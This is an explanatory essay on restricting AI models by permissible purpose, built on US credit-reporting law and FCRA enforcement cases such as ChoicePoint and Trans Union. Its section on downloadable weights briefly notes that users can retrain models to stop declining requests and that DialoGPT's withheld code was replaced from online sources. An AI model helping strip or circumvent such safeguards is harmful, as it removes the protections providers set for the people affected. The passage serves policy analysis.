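# Restricting AI by Permissible Purpose Rather Than by Capability

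## What does it mean to restrict an AI system by purpose?

Restricting an artificial intelligence (AI) system by purpose means listing the reasons for which people may use it and forbidding every other use. Such a rule is called a permissible-purpose rule, a name that comes from American credit reporting. Since 1970 the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) has let firms that compile reports on people's finances supply them for listed purposes, such as deciding on a loan or a job. The United States Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* allows this "under the following circumstances and no other". European data protection law has a related principle, purpose limitation, which bars an organisation that collects personal data for one stated purpose from using it for an incompatible one. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier want to extend that principle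 from data to trained AI models.

Most of the rules that AI companies set for their customers are instead prohibited-use lists, which name some forbidden uses and allow the rest. A third approach, the capability rule, depends on what the model can do, or on a proxy such as the amount of computing used to train it, regardless of how the customer plans to use it.

### One model, three customers

Suppose a company offers a model that analyses human voices. A recording of speech carries a lot of information besides the words, and *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) lists identity, health and emotional state among this other information. Three customers want the model. A hospital hopes to find patients with untreated depression. An insurer wants to know which applicants for life cover are depressed so it can charge them more or turn them away. A stalker has a clip from a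 podcast and wants to know whether the speaker is the woman who changed her name and moved to get away from him.

The first two customers are a variation on a case in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*. In that paper, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine medical researchers who build a depression detector from the voices of volunteer psychiatric patients, and ask what happens if the model reaches the insurance industry or a firm that evaluates job interviews.

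Software can already estimate how depressed a person is from their speech, but only roughly. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested a speech model on about 2,000 recorded calls between members of a US health plan and their case managers. In each call, the case manager had read out a standard depression questionnaire. The researchers masked that part and had the model estimate the member's score from the rest of the conversation. On the 671 calls in the blind test, the estimates were off by an average of about four points on a scale from 0 to 24, which is promising but too inaccurate for diagnosis. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 evaluations of such systems and found real-world testing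 in only 8% of them. A hospital has reason to wait for better evidence, but an insurer may not, since a score that does modestly better than chance can still pay for itself over thousands of applicants.

General-purpose models can do some of this too, though nobody built them for it. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 13 audio models on eight personal traits, using about 22,000 clips. The models they classed as open-source identified the speaker's gender correctly 93% of the time on average, and the best model identified income correctly 61% of the time. No model reached 50% on health status, so the general models are for now a poor substitute for the hospital's specialised one.

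Under a permissible-purpose rule, the list of permitted uses for voice analysis might have only one entry, the diagnosis and treatment of patients who have agreed to it. This would allow a hospital's use but exclude an insurer's or a stalker's, even if the list's author had never thought of either. It would also exclude harmless users the author hadn't thought of, such as a linguist who studies accents or a radio archive with unlabelled tapes, until somebody amended the list.

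A prohibited-use list allows any use it doesn't forbid, so its protection depends on how well its author foresees harm. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) collects examples. Google's 2023 policy ruled out "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities", and Meta's policy for its Llama 2 model ruled out violating "the law or others' rights". On paper, both would prohibit the stalker's use, but they would allow the insurer's wherever pricing by voice is lawful. Some of the OpenRAIL licences, which attach conditions to downloadable models, forbid use "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". That wording has the odd result of creating a problem for the hospital but probably not for the insurer.

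Capability rules would most likely miss the voice model altogether. The best-known American attempt at one, California's Senate Bill 1047, applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations to train. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out how fast that stand-in went stale: in the same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many of the leading ones at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell under the threshold. (Their own preference is to regulate the large developers as companies, whatever the model or the use.)

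Rules that refer directly to dangerous abilities do no better with voices. OpenAI sorts its models by whether they reach a "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says its two new voice models could not plausibly count as High in any of these when they work without handing tasks to a stronger model. OpenAI does regard recognising a speaker as a risk. It tested these models for it, and its *GPT-4o System Card* had already listed it as a risk of an earlier model, but it falls outside the capability categories. A legislator could make voice analysis itself the trigger, but then the hospital would face the same restriction as the stalker. The advantage of a capability rule is that nobody needs to find out what a customer intends to do.

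### Purpose, use, user and capability

Discussions of AI policy often confuse capability, use, user and purpose. The capability is what the model could do, such as estimate depression from speech. The use is what somebody does with it, such as feeding in a phone call to get a depression score. The user is the clerk who does this, or the firm that employs the clerk. The purpose is what the score is for.

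Use and purpose are the easiest pair to confuse, but a study by Karlin and colleagues shows how they differ. The health plan in the study belongs to a group that both insures and treats people. The researchers wanted to find depression earlier so that members could get help. The same company could compute the same score from the same call with the same model and give it to an underwriter. The capability, use and user would be identical, and no one could tell from the recording which purpose it served. Members had consented to recording "for quality and training purposes", and a hospital network's review board classed the project as quality improvement. The board may have been right, but a purpose stated so loosely excludes very little, and few people who hear that phrase on the telephone will expect software to estimate how depressed they are.

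Checking who the user is does not establish the purpose of a query either. If the stalker is a nurse at the hospital, he has a real login at an institution with a permitted purpose, but his query about the podcast is still outside that purpose.

A provider can vary the restrictions on an AI model while its capability stays the same. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes its two top products as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This is vetted access, in which the provider releases a model or feature only to customers it has checked. Without vetted access, a filter on the subject of a query blocks honest people along with dangerous ones. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic told researchers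 that Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug-development queries, even from scientists with good purposes, because the same knowledge can serve harmful ends.

OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* deliberately combines different kinds of restriction. The company considers the applicant's biosafety and security controls, which concern the user, and the "intended use case", which comes close to purpose. Even after approving an applicant, it blocks output associated with weapons, whatever the stated reason.

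A developer can often choose which of the four to act on. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), an early account of how companies might control what people do with their models, gives the example of a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, which would remove the capability for everyone, or it could leave the model unchanged, vet customers, and refuse those who want it for diagnosis. The second method is cheaper and keeps the model useful, but it works only if customers tell the truth or the developer can catch them lying.

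### The parts of a purpose regime

A working regime needs a list of purposes, certification, verification, rules for resale, records, inspection and penalties. The hospital's case shows what each is for.

It matters who writes the list of permitted purposes. Congress wrote the one for credit reports, while AI companies write their own usage policies. Shevlane answers the objection that controlled access concentrates power in developers' hands by saying that governments or independent bodies could set the terms instead. Suppose a legislature writes the list and includes "diagnosis and treatment". The hospital then makes a purpose certification, a formal statement of what it wants access for and that it will use it for nothing else, as the FCRA requires of users of credit reports. Because the statement could be false, the provider has to check that the hospital exists, that it treats depression,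 and that the person using the system works there.

The hospital will often have no contact with the model's provider, because it will buy a screening app from a software firm that pays for access to the model and builds the app on it. Unless the regime requires this reseller to demand certifications from its own customers, the insurer can buy the app without one.

A query log records who asked what, when, and for what stated reason. An inspector can compare the log with the hospital's appointment book and ask about recordings of people who were never patients, which is how the nurse might get caught. The inspector needs both documents, and the provider normally holds only one. Penalties have to apply to both the person who certified falsely and the provider who took the money without checking. Without a log, there would be little evidence of either offence.

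### Hosted access and downloadable weights

Nearly all of these parts require someone to handle queries before they reach the model. Whether anyone does depends on how the developer releases the model.

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, its weights. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let customers send queries, or publish the file for download. In the first arrangement, customers can use the model without having a copy of it, which Shevlane compares to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

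A provider that hosts an AI system can intervene at every query. It can require a login and a certification, refuse a request, cap the number of requests, keep a log, and shut out a customer who breaks the rules. It can also change the rules later. OpenAI did much of this with GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020. According to Shevlane, OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage, and disallowed others, such as spam. It judged the rest, including social media posts, case by case. OpenAI's current voice service checks speech during the conversation and can end the call.

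These controls stop working once a user downloads the model, because the provider no longer sees the queries and cannot log or refuse them. The user can retrain the model to stop declining requests and pass copies to people who never agreed to any terms. The developer cannot recall the file. A licence may still forbid certain purposes, but the licensor cannot detect a breach unless the user makes it public. Developers have tried intermediate measures, including software keys and encrypted weights, but Shevlane calls the effort "an uphill struggle". Leaving something out of the release doesn't help much either. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could get it working with substitute code found online.

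Hosting a model lets the provider control its use but doesn't guarantee that the provider will. When Wang and colleagues asked models to guess private traits from a voice, most of the open-source ones almost never refused. Among the hosted ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio declined every question about the speaker's weight and 94% of those about income. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 61% of the income questions and fewer than 2% of those about gender. These refusals limit use, but they would block a doctor as often as a stalker. The provider also loses control of an answer once the model has given it. If an insurer has saved a depression score in a spreadsheet, the provider can no more recall it than it could a downloaded file.

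### Why credit reports and data protection

Credit reporting is a precedent because it has a full permissible-purpose rule, with a closed list of purposes and compulsory certification, and more than fifty years of practice to judge it by. Data protection is the other precedent because it applies a purpose rule to almost every kind of organisation, and has continued to do so despite critics who think large-scale data analysis made the principle obsolete. Biega and Finck (2021) reject that claim in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*.

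The comparison is weakest at the product itself. A credit report is a narrow document about one person with a few obvious uses, whereas a general-purpose model will answer almost anything. *AI Model Registries* (2024) notes that American regulators already require makers of medical devices and pesticides to state an intended use, but that this is harder to do for an AI model. The paper gives an example of a description any developer could easily provide: "This model generates strings of text based on prompts". That description fits every language model on the market, so it would not rule out any use.

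## How does US law tie a credit report to a permitted purpose?

Under the FCRA, a firm that compiles and sells reports on people is a consumer reporting agency, and its reports are consumer reports, of which credit reports are the best-known kind. Section 1681b of the United States Code lists the circumstances in which an agency may supply a consumer report. Other sections require the agency to find out who its customers are and why they want the reports, and give the people covered by the reports ways to discover misuse and sue over it.

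### The list of purposes

An agency may supply a report in response to a court order or on the written instructions of the person the report describes. It may also supply one to a customer who intends to use it for a credit transaction, employment, insurance underwriting, a decision on a government licence or benefit that depends on the applicant's finances, or the valuation of an existing debt. A catch-all entry covers anyone who "otherwise has a legitimate business need" in certain transactions. Congress has extended the list as needs came up, adding grand jury subpoenas in 1989, child support agencies in 1996 and two further kinds of subpoena in 2021.

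Most of the permitted purposes are narrower than they sound. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced the Act from the beginning. Its *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011), a staff report that does not bind the courts, describes many requests that qualify and many that do not.

| Entry | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Court order | An order signed by a judge | A subpoena that only a lawyer has signed |
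| Written instructions | "I authorize you to procure a consumer report on me" | "I understand that where appropriate, credit bureau reports may be obtained" |
| Credit | A lender reviews an open account | A lender looks up a former customer who has paid off and closed the account |
| Employment | An employer considers a worker for promotion, with written permission | A district attorney checks on grand jurors |
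| Insurance | An insurer sets the price of a policy | An insurer investigates a claim |
| Government licence or benefit | A benefits office that must by law consider applicants' finances | A company looks into its rival for a radio licence |
| Legitimate business need | A shop accepts a personal cheque | A lawyer wonders whether somebody is worth suing |

Of the permitted purposes, employment has the most conditions. An employer must tell the applicant about the report in a separate document, get written permission, and certify to the agency that it has done both. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy. Marketing is not a permitted purpose, with one exception that dates from 1996. Lenders and insurers may get limited information about people who have not applied to them if they make those people a firm offer, though anyone can opt out of having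 their information shared this way.

Other entries are more open-ended. The one for written instructions doesn't specify a purpose, so a person can permit a use that nobody in Congress thought of. But a business with an unlisted purpose can also ask people to sign such instructions, and those who need something from the business may not feel free to refuse.

From 1970 the catch-all covered any legitimate business need in connection with a transaction "involving the consumer", but in 1996 Congress narrowed it to transactions that the consumer initiates and reviews of existing accounts. FTC staff say that under the new wording a car dealer has no permissible purpose when somebody asks about prices, and usually none when she takes a test drive. The dealer does have one if she applies for credit or offers a personal cheque, but not if she pays cash.

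Judges have disagreed sharply about what the credit entry covers. In 2002 police in San Bruno, California, found Maria Pintos's car on the street with an expired registration and had it towed. She did not pay the charges, and the towing company sold the car for less than she owed. A collection agency took over the debt and obtained her credit report from Experian, one of the large consumer reporting agencies. In *Pintos v. Pacific Creditors Association* (2010), a Ninth Circuit appeals panel split two to one over whether this was a "credit transaction involving the consumer". The majority thought it was not, because Pintos had never asked anyone to tow her car. The third judge replied that leaving an unregistered car on a public street "is asking to have one's car towed".

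Seven judges wanted the full court to rehear the case. Chief Judge Kozinski pointed out that another part of the Act sets special conditions for credit transactions "not initiated by the consumer", which would be pointless if the credit entry already excluded them. Judge Gould worried that towing would become more expensive for everyone if collectors could not see reports. They lost the vote, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2011, according to insideARM, a news site for the collection industry. Kozinski's textual argument is strong, and the dispute suggests that even a short list of permitted purposes for one narrow product can leave a lot of room for interpretation.

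### Certification and verification

A list of permitted purposes alone would not have stopped the abuse that Congress had evidence of when it passed the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over most of the FTC's rule-making role in 2011, quoted that evidence in the Federal Register (2022). A television reporter had asked 20 credit bureaus for reports on people to whom a fictitious company supposedly meant to offer credit, and had obtained ten. The stated purpose was acceptable, but half the bureaus evidently had not checked that the company existed.

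The U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures*, section 1681e, requires prospective customers to identify themselves and to certify the purposes for which they want the information and that they will use it for nothing else. Before supplying a report to a new customer, a credit reporting agency must make "a reasonable effort" to verify the customer's identity and the certified uses. Even then, it must refuse to supply a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe the customer will not use it for a listed purpose.

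How much effort is reasonable depends on the customer. FTC staff suggested visiting the customer's premises, checking references, looking up the business in licensing records, and reading the application for inconsistencies. The FTC accused the data broker ChoicePoint of neglecting such checks on customers who turned out to be identity thieves.

A customer that normally has a permissible purpose, such as a bank, can certify once for all its later requests. A lawyer or private detective, who might want a report for a permissible or an impermissible purpose, has to certify each time. In either case the certification must state the customer's actual purposes, so a bank may not copy out the whole list of permissible ones. The staff expected a credit reporting agency that doubted a customer to demand a certification for every report or audit the customer, and to cut off anyone who requested reports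 for impermissible purposes.

In the Pintos case, the Ninth Circuit rejected Experian's argument that the collection agency's blanket promise to use reports lawfully was enough. The court said section 1681e requires more than "a subscriber's general promise to obey the law". Experian did not have to investigate each request, but it did have to vet the collection agency. In practice, most of the checking therefore happens when a customer signs up. A customer who passes can then send any number of requests, and nobody examines them individually unless something looks wrong.

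### "Reason to believe"

For the commercial purposes on the list, an agency may supply a report to a person "which it has reason to believe" intends to use it in a permitted way. The test is what the agency had grounds to believe, even if the customer intended something else. An agency that vets a customer properly can therefore supply the report lawfully even if the customer lied convincingly. But if the agency ignores warning signs, having the customer's certifications on file does not make supplying the report lawful.

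Unlike the agency, the customer, whom the Act calls the user, knows its own purpose. Until 1996, section 1681b restricted only the agencies. Congress then prohibited users from obtaining or using a report unless they have a listed purpose and have certified it. This prohibition does not contain the words "reason to believe", so the user is responsible for the truth of what it certified, while the agency is responsible for the quality of its checks.

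### A landlord checks an applicant

Suppose a landlord wants to screen applicants for his apartments. He opens an account with a consumer reporting agency, identifies himself, and certifies that he will use reports only to assess prospective tenants. The agency confirms that he rents out property. Landlords normally have a permissible purpose, so this one certification can cover the reports he orders later.

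When a woman applies for an apartment, she initiates a transaction, which gives the landlord a legitimate business need for a credit report on her. Unlike an employer, he doesn't need her consent. The agency sends him the report and records that he received it. If he rejects her even partly because of the report, he has to tell her so.

She can then ask the agency for her file. Section 1681g entitles her to the name of everyone who obtained a report on her in the past year, or in the past two years if the purpose was employment. On request, she can also get the landlord's address and telephone number. If he had bought the report through a tenant-screening firm, the entry would still have to identify him, because a reseller must tell the original agency who the end user is.

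If the same landlord orders a report on his daughter's new boyfriend, the order looks just like the last one to the agency. The boyfriend is best placed to notice the problem, because he knows he never applied for a flat. But he has to request his file within a year and question the unfamiliar name, and section 1681g doesn't entitle him to be told why the landlord wanted the report. If he complains and the agency confirms that the landlord had no permissible purpose, the agency may, according to FTC staff, either mark the entry as improper or delete it. Deleting it cleans up the boyfriend's file but also removes evidence against the landlord.

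### Lawsuits and prison

A consumer who finds an unfamiliar company's inquiry on their credit report can sue. The law firm Orrick's *9th Circuit allows FCRA action to move forward against national bank* (2019) describes a woman who found numerous inquiries from Capital One on her credit report, though she said she had no credit relationship with the bank. Capital One argued that she had not alleged enough to support a claim, and a district court dismissed her case.

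In *Nayab v. Capital One*, the Ninth Circuit revived Nayab's lawsuit and settled two points. First, obtaining a credit report for an unauthorised purpose is itself an injury, even if the bank never publishes or uses the report. Second, Nayab did not have to work out the bank's purpose. She had to state facts that made a permitted purpose unlikely, and the bank then had to say what its purpose was. The court reasoned that this fact is "peculiarly within the knowledge of the defendant", as quoted in Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Eases Path for FCRA Plaintiffs*. One judge dissented on the second point and considered her complaint inadequate.

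A plaintiff's damages depend on the user's state of mind. Under *15 USC 1681n*, anyone who wilfully breaks the Act owes the consumer either her actual losses or between $100 and $1,000, and the court may add punitive damages. An individual who obtains a report under false pretences, or knowing that he has no permissible purpose, owes her losses or $1,000, whichever is greater. According to the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, he also owes the agency damages on the same scale. For a negligent breach, the consumer recovers only her actual losses.

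That last limit defeated a negligence claim in the Ninth Circuit's *Patterson v. Wells Fargo & Company* (2026). Three people alleged that the bank had opened accounts they never applied for in their names and had then obtained their credit reports. The court threw out their negligence claim because they had alleged stress, embarrassment and expense without supporting facts. It allowed their claim of wilful violation to proceed, but one judge dissented because he or she thought the allegations fitted an unintentional error just as well. People can seldom prove that improper access to their credit file caused them a loss, so many plaintiffs probably have to show wilfulness to recover anything.

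Lying to an agency to get information on a consumer is also a crime. The U.S. Code's *Obtaining information under false pretenses* sets a penalty of a fine, up to two years in prison, or both for anyone who does this "knowingly and willfully." The maximum prison term was one year until Congress raised it in 1996. Under the U.S. Code's *15 USCS § 1681r* (2018), an agency employee who knowingly and willfully gives information to someone with no right to it also faces up to two years. Because the act must be knowing and willful, the landlord who certified that he would check only prospective tenants and then looked up the boyfriend could be prosecuted, but a landlord who mixed up two applicants could not.

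### The strict reading of 2022 and its withdrawal

In an advisory opinion on section 1681b, published in the Federal Register in July 2022, the CFPB said that a permissible purpose relates to one particular person. Some agencies search public records by name alone and send the customer a list of possible matches, which may include strangers from a sex offender registry. On the CFPB's reading, the agency has then supplied reports on all those strangers to a customer with no permissible purpose for them. A warning that a record "may not belong to your subject" does not make this permissible, since it tends to confirm that the agency had no reason to believe the record was about the right person.

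Second, the CFPB read the 1996 prohibition on users as strict. Some courts had excused users who had reason to believe that their purpose was permissible, but the CFPB noted that the decision those courts cited most often predated the prohibition. Its example was State Farm Bank, which settled a case in 2018 after its agents obtained reports on people who had never sought credit from it, because the agents had typed in the wrong details or picked the wrong person from a list. On this view, an honest mistake about identity still breaks the rule, although a user who was neither wilful nor negligent owes the consumer no damages.

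On 12 May 2025, less than three years after the opinion was issued, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) revoked it along with 66 other documents. The acting director, Russell Vought, gave three general reasons: the CFPB now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance; it was cutting back enforcement and so needed less guidance; and nobody had a strong claim to have relied on nonbinding documents. The notice contains no specific criticism of the 2022 opinion, and it describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

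Section 1681b itself did not change. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025) reminded the firm's clients that consumers could still sue under the FCRA and that the CFPB still listed consumer reporting among its priorities. A year later, Wells Fargo argued that it had reasonably believed three plaintiffs were its customers. The Ninth Circuit ruled that this belief would not establish a permissible purpose, because the plaintiffs had not initiated any transaction. The decision is unpublished and sets no precedent, but the judges based it on the Act's wording and earlier cases, without citing the CFPB's opinion.

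## How well has the credit-report rule been enforced?

Public enforcement of the FCRA has been sparse. By July 2011 the FTC had brought 87 actions in about 40 years, or about two a year, according to the FTC staff's history of the Act. Those actions cover every kind of violation, including inaccurate reports and employers who failed to tell rejected applicants about a report. The staff cite 13 cases as examples in which the FTC enforced the permissible-purpose requirement, seven of them against resellers. The total for the whole federal government is higher because banking regulators police most banks separately.

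Until 1996 the FTC could order a company to stop violating the FCRA but could not seek civil penalties under it. In several cases from the 1980s, companies broke both the FCRA and a law against lending discrimination, and all the penalties came under the second law. In 1996 Congress allowed penalties of up to $2,500 per FCRA violation, but only for knowing violations that form a pattern or practice. Courts also have to consider what the company can afford. The staff history gives four examples of penalties, and the orders suspended two of them, one of $2 million and one of $500,000.

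FTC staff wrote more than 430 opinion letters on what the Act allows, about five for every case the agency brought. These letters may have prevented a good deal of misuse by companies that wanted to comply.

### Trans Union's marketing lists

In 1987 Trans Union, one of the three national credit bureaus, began selling names and addresses picked from its credit files to companies that send catalogues, sweepstakes entries and other advertising. Everyone on the basic list had at least two credit accounts. Customers could also buy narrower lists, with titles such as "Empty Nesters" and "Suburban Elite", or ask for people with a credit card limit above $10,000. They got only names and addresses, but knew that everyone on the list met the criteria.

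The FTC thought these sales broke the Act. *Trans Union v. FIC*, a Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, describes most of the dispute that followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Trans Union starts selling the lists |
| 1992 | The FTC files a complaint |
| 1994 | The FTC's commissioners rule against Trans Union without a trial |
| 1996 | An appeals court sends the case back for more evidence |
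| 1998 | An FTC judge holds a trial and rules against Trans Union |
| 2000 | The commissioners order Trans Union to stop |
| April 2001 | The appeals court upholds the order |
| June 2002 | The Supreme Court declines to hear the case |

Whether marketing was a permitted purpose was the easier question. Trans Union argued that its customers had a "legitimate business need" for the lists. The appeals court rejected this argument in *Trans Union Corporation, Petitioner v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (Williams, 1996). Judge Stephen Williams accepted the FTC's view that a company selling goods has such a need only if the consumer sought to start the transaction.

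The harder question was whether a mailing list was a consumer report at all, because the Act's list of purposes applies only to consumer reports. Information in a consumer report must bear on something like a person's creditworthiness, character or way of life. Somebody must also use it, expect to use it or have collected it to judge whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance or a job. In 1994 the FTC had reasoned that the lists were consumer reports because the same information appeared in ordinary credit reports. Williams pointed out that a bare list of names would then be a consumer report too, which even the FTC denied. The FTC had also let a competitor, TRW, sell lists selected by age or zip code as part of a settlement. Williams thought a Beverly Hills zip code revealed at least as much about creditworthiness as having once borrowed money.

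So the FTC had to prove that lenders used this kind of information. At the 1998 trial, its lawyers presented evidence on how lenders calculate credit scores. They also offered a survey in which, the FTC reported, 68% of respondents found it unacceptable to compile marketing lists from credit reports. The commissioners concluded in 2000 that a person's age and even the existence of a credit account counted as consumer-report information, but that names, addresses and social security numbers did not.

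Trans Union also argued that the ban violated its right to free speech. The appeals court disagreed in April 2001, reasoning that the lists addressed no public issue and that the government had a substantial interest in keeping credit information private. The FTC then announced that the company had ten days to stop selling the lists. In October the court refused to rehear the case and added that releasing the information was itself the harm. Two Supreme Court justices wanted to hear the company's appeal but were outvoted, according to *Credit Header*, a page by the credit bureaus' trade association, CDIA.

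The FTC needed nine years to win, and by then Trans Union had been selling marketing lists for fourteen. Fighting probably benefited the company, since TRW had accepted limits on its own lists years earlier. The case also shows that even when the law sets out a closed list of permissible purposes, a company that can't argue its customers' purpose is included can still argue that the restriction doesn't apply to its product.

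### ChoicePoint and its false customers

Trans Union sold to real companies that were open about what they wanted. The data broker ChoicePoint sold to criminals who had invented businesses.

ChoicePoint had more than 50,000 subscribers, including insurers, landlords, banks, private investigators and debt collectors. A business that wanted an account had to send documents showing that it was legitimate and had a lawful purpose. The FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2006) accused ChoicePoint of approving applications that contradicted themselves. Some gave one business address on the tax documents and another on the utility bill. Others came with incorporation papers for a suspended company, or a tax registration that had lapsed days before. ChoicePoint also accepted telephone bills charged at the residential rate as proof that a business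 was legitimate.

ChoicePoint approved applicants who had left their last name blank. It accepted applications faxed from public shops, and applications from supposedly separate companies that had used the same fax machine. In some cases its own reports linked the applicant to possible fraud involving another person's social security number. ChoicePoint sold identity-verification services to other firms, so it almost certainly had the means to check.

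ChoicePoint received more warnings after the accounts opened. Between 2001 and 2005, law enforcement agencies sent it subpoenas that alerted it to fraudulent accounts. One subscriber had a disconnected telephone, a false address and a credit card in an unconnected person's name, and paid only with money orders from several issuers. ChoicePoint kept sending that subscriber reports. Meanwhile, the company told the public that every customer had to pass "a rigorous credentialing process".

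In February 2005 ChoicePoint warned about 35,000 California residents, as state law required, that it might have given their details to people with no lawful purpose. It later warned another 128,000 people, most of them in other states, for a total of 163,000. The details included birth dates and Social Security numbers, and the buyers also got nearly 10,000 credit reports. The government linked at least 800 identity thefts to these sales. ChoicePoint settled the case without admitting that it had broken the law.

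### Comparing volume with purpose

One subscriber in the FTC complaint claimed to lease apartments. Over a fairly short period, it bought far more reports than there were rental units on its application, and ChoicePoint did not ask why.

Suppose the application had mentioned 40 apartments. If half of them change tenants each year and each vacancy attracts five applicants, the landlord needs about 100 reports a year, or eight a month. Requests for 600 reports in one month would be far too many, since even if every apartment fell vacant that month, five applicants for each would account for only 200. Any one of the 600 requests could look normal, so the problem is visible only in the total.

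This check takes little work, because the agency already has the number of apartments from the application and the number of reports from its billing records. Beyond that, it needs only a rough idea of how many reports a landlord uses. A high number gives the agency a reason to ask for an explanation before it sends more, though it doesn't prove fraud, since a new building might attract hundreds of applicants at once.

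A fraudster who expects the check can claim to own 4,000 apartments. But a landlord of that size ought to have an office, staff and a long trail of property records, so a visit would expose this lie more easily than a smaller one. He could also spread his orders over several accounts, and the shared fax numbers suggest that some of ChoicePoint's customers did something like this. The check can't catch small-scale misuse, such as a real landlord looking up his daughter's boyfriend, because one extra report doesn't stand out when he orders 100 a year.

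### The penalty and the court order

The FTC said ChoicePoint agreed to pay a $10 million civil penalty, then the largest in the agency's history, and another $5 million for consumers. ChoicePoint also paid 44 states $500,000, according to InternetNews' *ChoicePoint Settles With 44 States in Data Losses*.

How severe ChoicePoint's penalty was depends on what counts as a violation. If each of the nearly 10,000 credit reports counts as one, the maximum at $2,500 each was about $25 million. ChoicePoint paid 40% of that, or about $1,000 a report. The law firm Kelley Drye calculated in *ChoicePoint* that the maximum would have passed $400 million if the government had proved a violation for each of the 163,000 people. That figure was theoretical, because the government would have had to show that all those people's details amounted to consumer reports. The lower maximum is more realistic, and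 by that measure the penalty was substantial.

The court order also required ChoicePoint to verify the identity of businesses that applied for consumer reports, visit some of their premises, and audit how subscribers used the reports. If it learned that a subscriber had obtained a report for an impermissible purpose, it had to close the account. It also had to keep detailed records on subscribers and, every two years until 2026, hire an independent professional to examine its data security rather than whether customers were telling the truth about their purposes.

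Two years later, ChoicePoint broke the order. In April 2008 it switched off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases and did not notice for four months, the FTC alleged. During that time an unknown person searched the database for 30 days and exposed the details of 13,750 people. ChoicePoint reported the breach itself and paid $275,000, or $20 for each person affected. A new order required it to report to the FTC every two months for two years.

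### Clarity Services and Instant Checkmate

Better vetting of new customers would not have stopped Clarity Services, because it was a real company with a lawful business. It compiled reports on borrowers for payday lenders and others, and bought reports from larger agencies to resell. To win clients, it prepared presentations on how its data could have improved their past lending decisions. Lenders sometimes run this kind of analysis with old, anonymised records, but Clarity ordered current reports, with names attached, on people who had once applied to the prospective client for a loan.

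According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2015), Clarity obtained more than 190,000 reports for one presentation, over the objections of its own staff. Neither Clarity nor the lender involved had a permissible purpose. Clarity's request looked to the agency that supplied the reports like a reseller's order for a client.

Each order appeared as an inquiry on the person's credit file. When the prospective client learned of the orders and asked about them, Clarity asked the supplying agency to delete the inquiries. Clarity also had a policy of refusing to investigate when consumers disputed an inquiry, so the people best placed to spot the misuse had little chance of getting an answer from the company.

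Clarity and its president, Timothy Ranney, agreed to pay $8 million without admitting or denying the findings. That is about $42 for each report in the one large batch, though the penalty also covered other breaches. The case was the CFPB's tenth action under the FCRA, according to Carlton Fields' *CFPB Hits Credit Reporting Agency with $8 Million Penalty for FCRA Violations*. The order required quarterly audits for five years, covering who the end users were, their purpose for each report, and how many disputes consumers had raised about them. Counting disputes as well as reports is useful because it can flag a customer whose report volume looks normal.

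Instant Checkmate ran a website that sold background reports to the public, so anyone could look up a person's addresses, arrests, marriages and divorces. The FTC considered it a consumer reporting agency because its advertising encouraged landlords to "check out tenants before they rent". In 2014, the FTC alleged that the company nonetheless did not ask users to identify themselves or certify a purpose. The company paid $525,000 to settle.

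In 2023 the FTC brought a second case against Instant Checkmate, this time joined by a similar company, TruthFinder. Their websites carried disclaimers, but they had bought search advertising on phrases such as "best background check for landlords". As in the first case, the FTC alleged that reports were supplied to people without a permissible purpose. It also accused the companies of making false claims about criminal records. They agreed to pay $5.8 million, about eleven times the earlier penalty, and the new order required them to review regularly whether they were operating as consumer reporting agencies. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Background Checkers for Inaccurate, Free Reports* (September 2023), the case was only the FTC's second FCRA filing that year.

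The companies' disclaimers raised a version of the question in Trans Union, because a report on somebody's arrests might fall under the Act when the seller markets it to landlords but not when it is marketed to curious neighbours. Sellers therefore have a reason to disclaim the purposes that would bring them under the Act, even if they know that many customers have those purposes.

### The data broker rule and the retreat of 2025

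In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule that would have removed much of that incentive. According to *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026), the rule would have treated information about a person's credit history, credit score, debt payments or income level as a consumer report, whatever the buyer wanted it for. It would have treated other information the same way if the buyer used it for a decision the Act covers, even if the seller never expected that use. Disclaimers like those of Instant Checkmate would have offered little protection.

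The proposal would also have treated a credit bureau as supplying a report when it sent out advertisements on another company's behalf, even if it did not hand over the data. It would have required a consumer's written instructions to identify the product, service or use that the report was for, which would have made it harder for a business to get around the list of purposes by having people sign a vague form.

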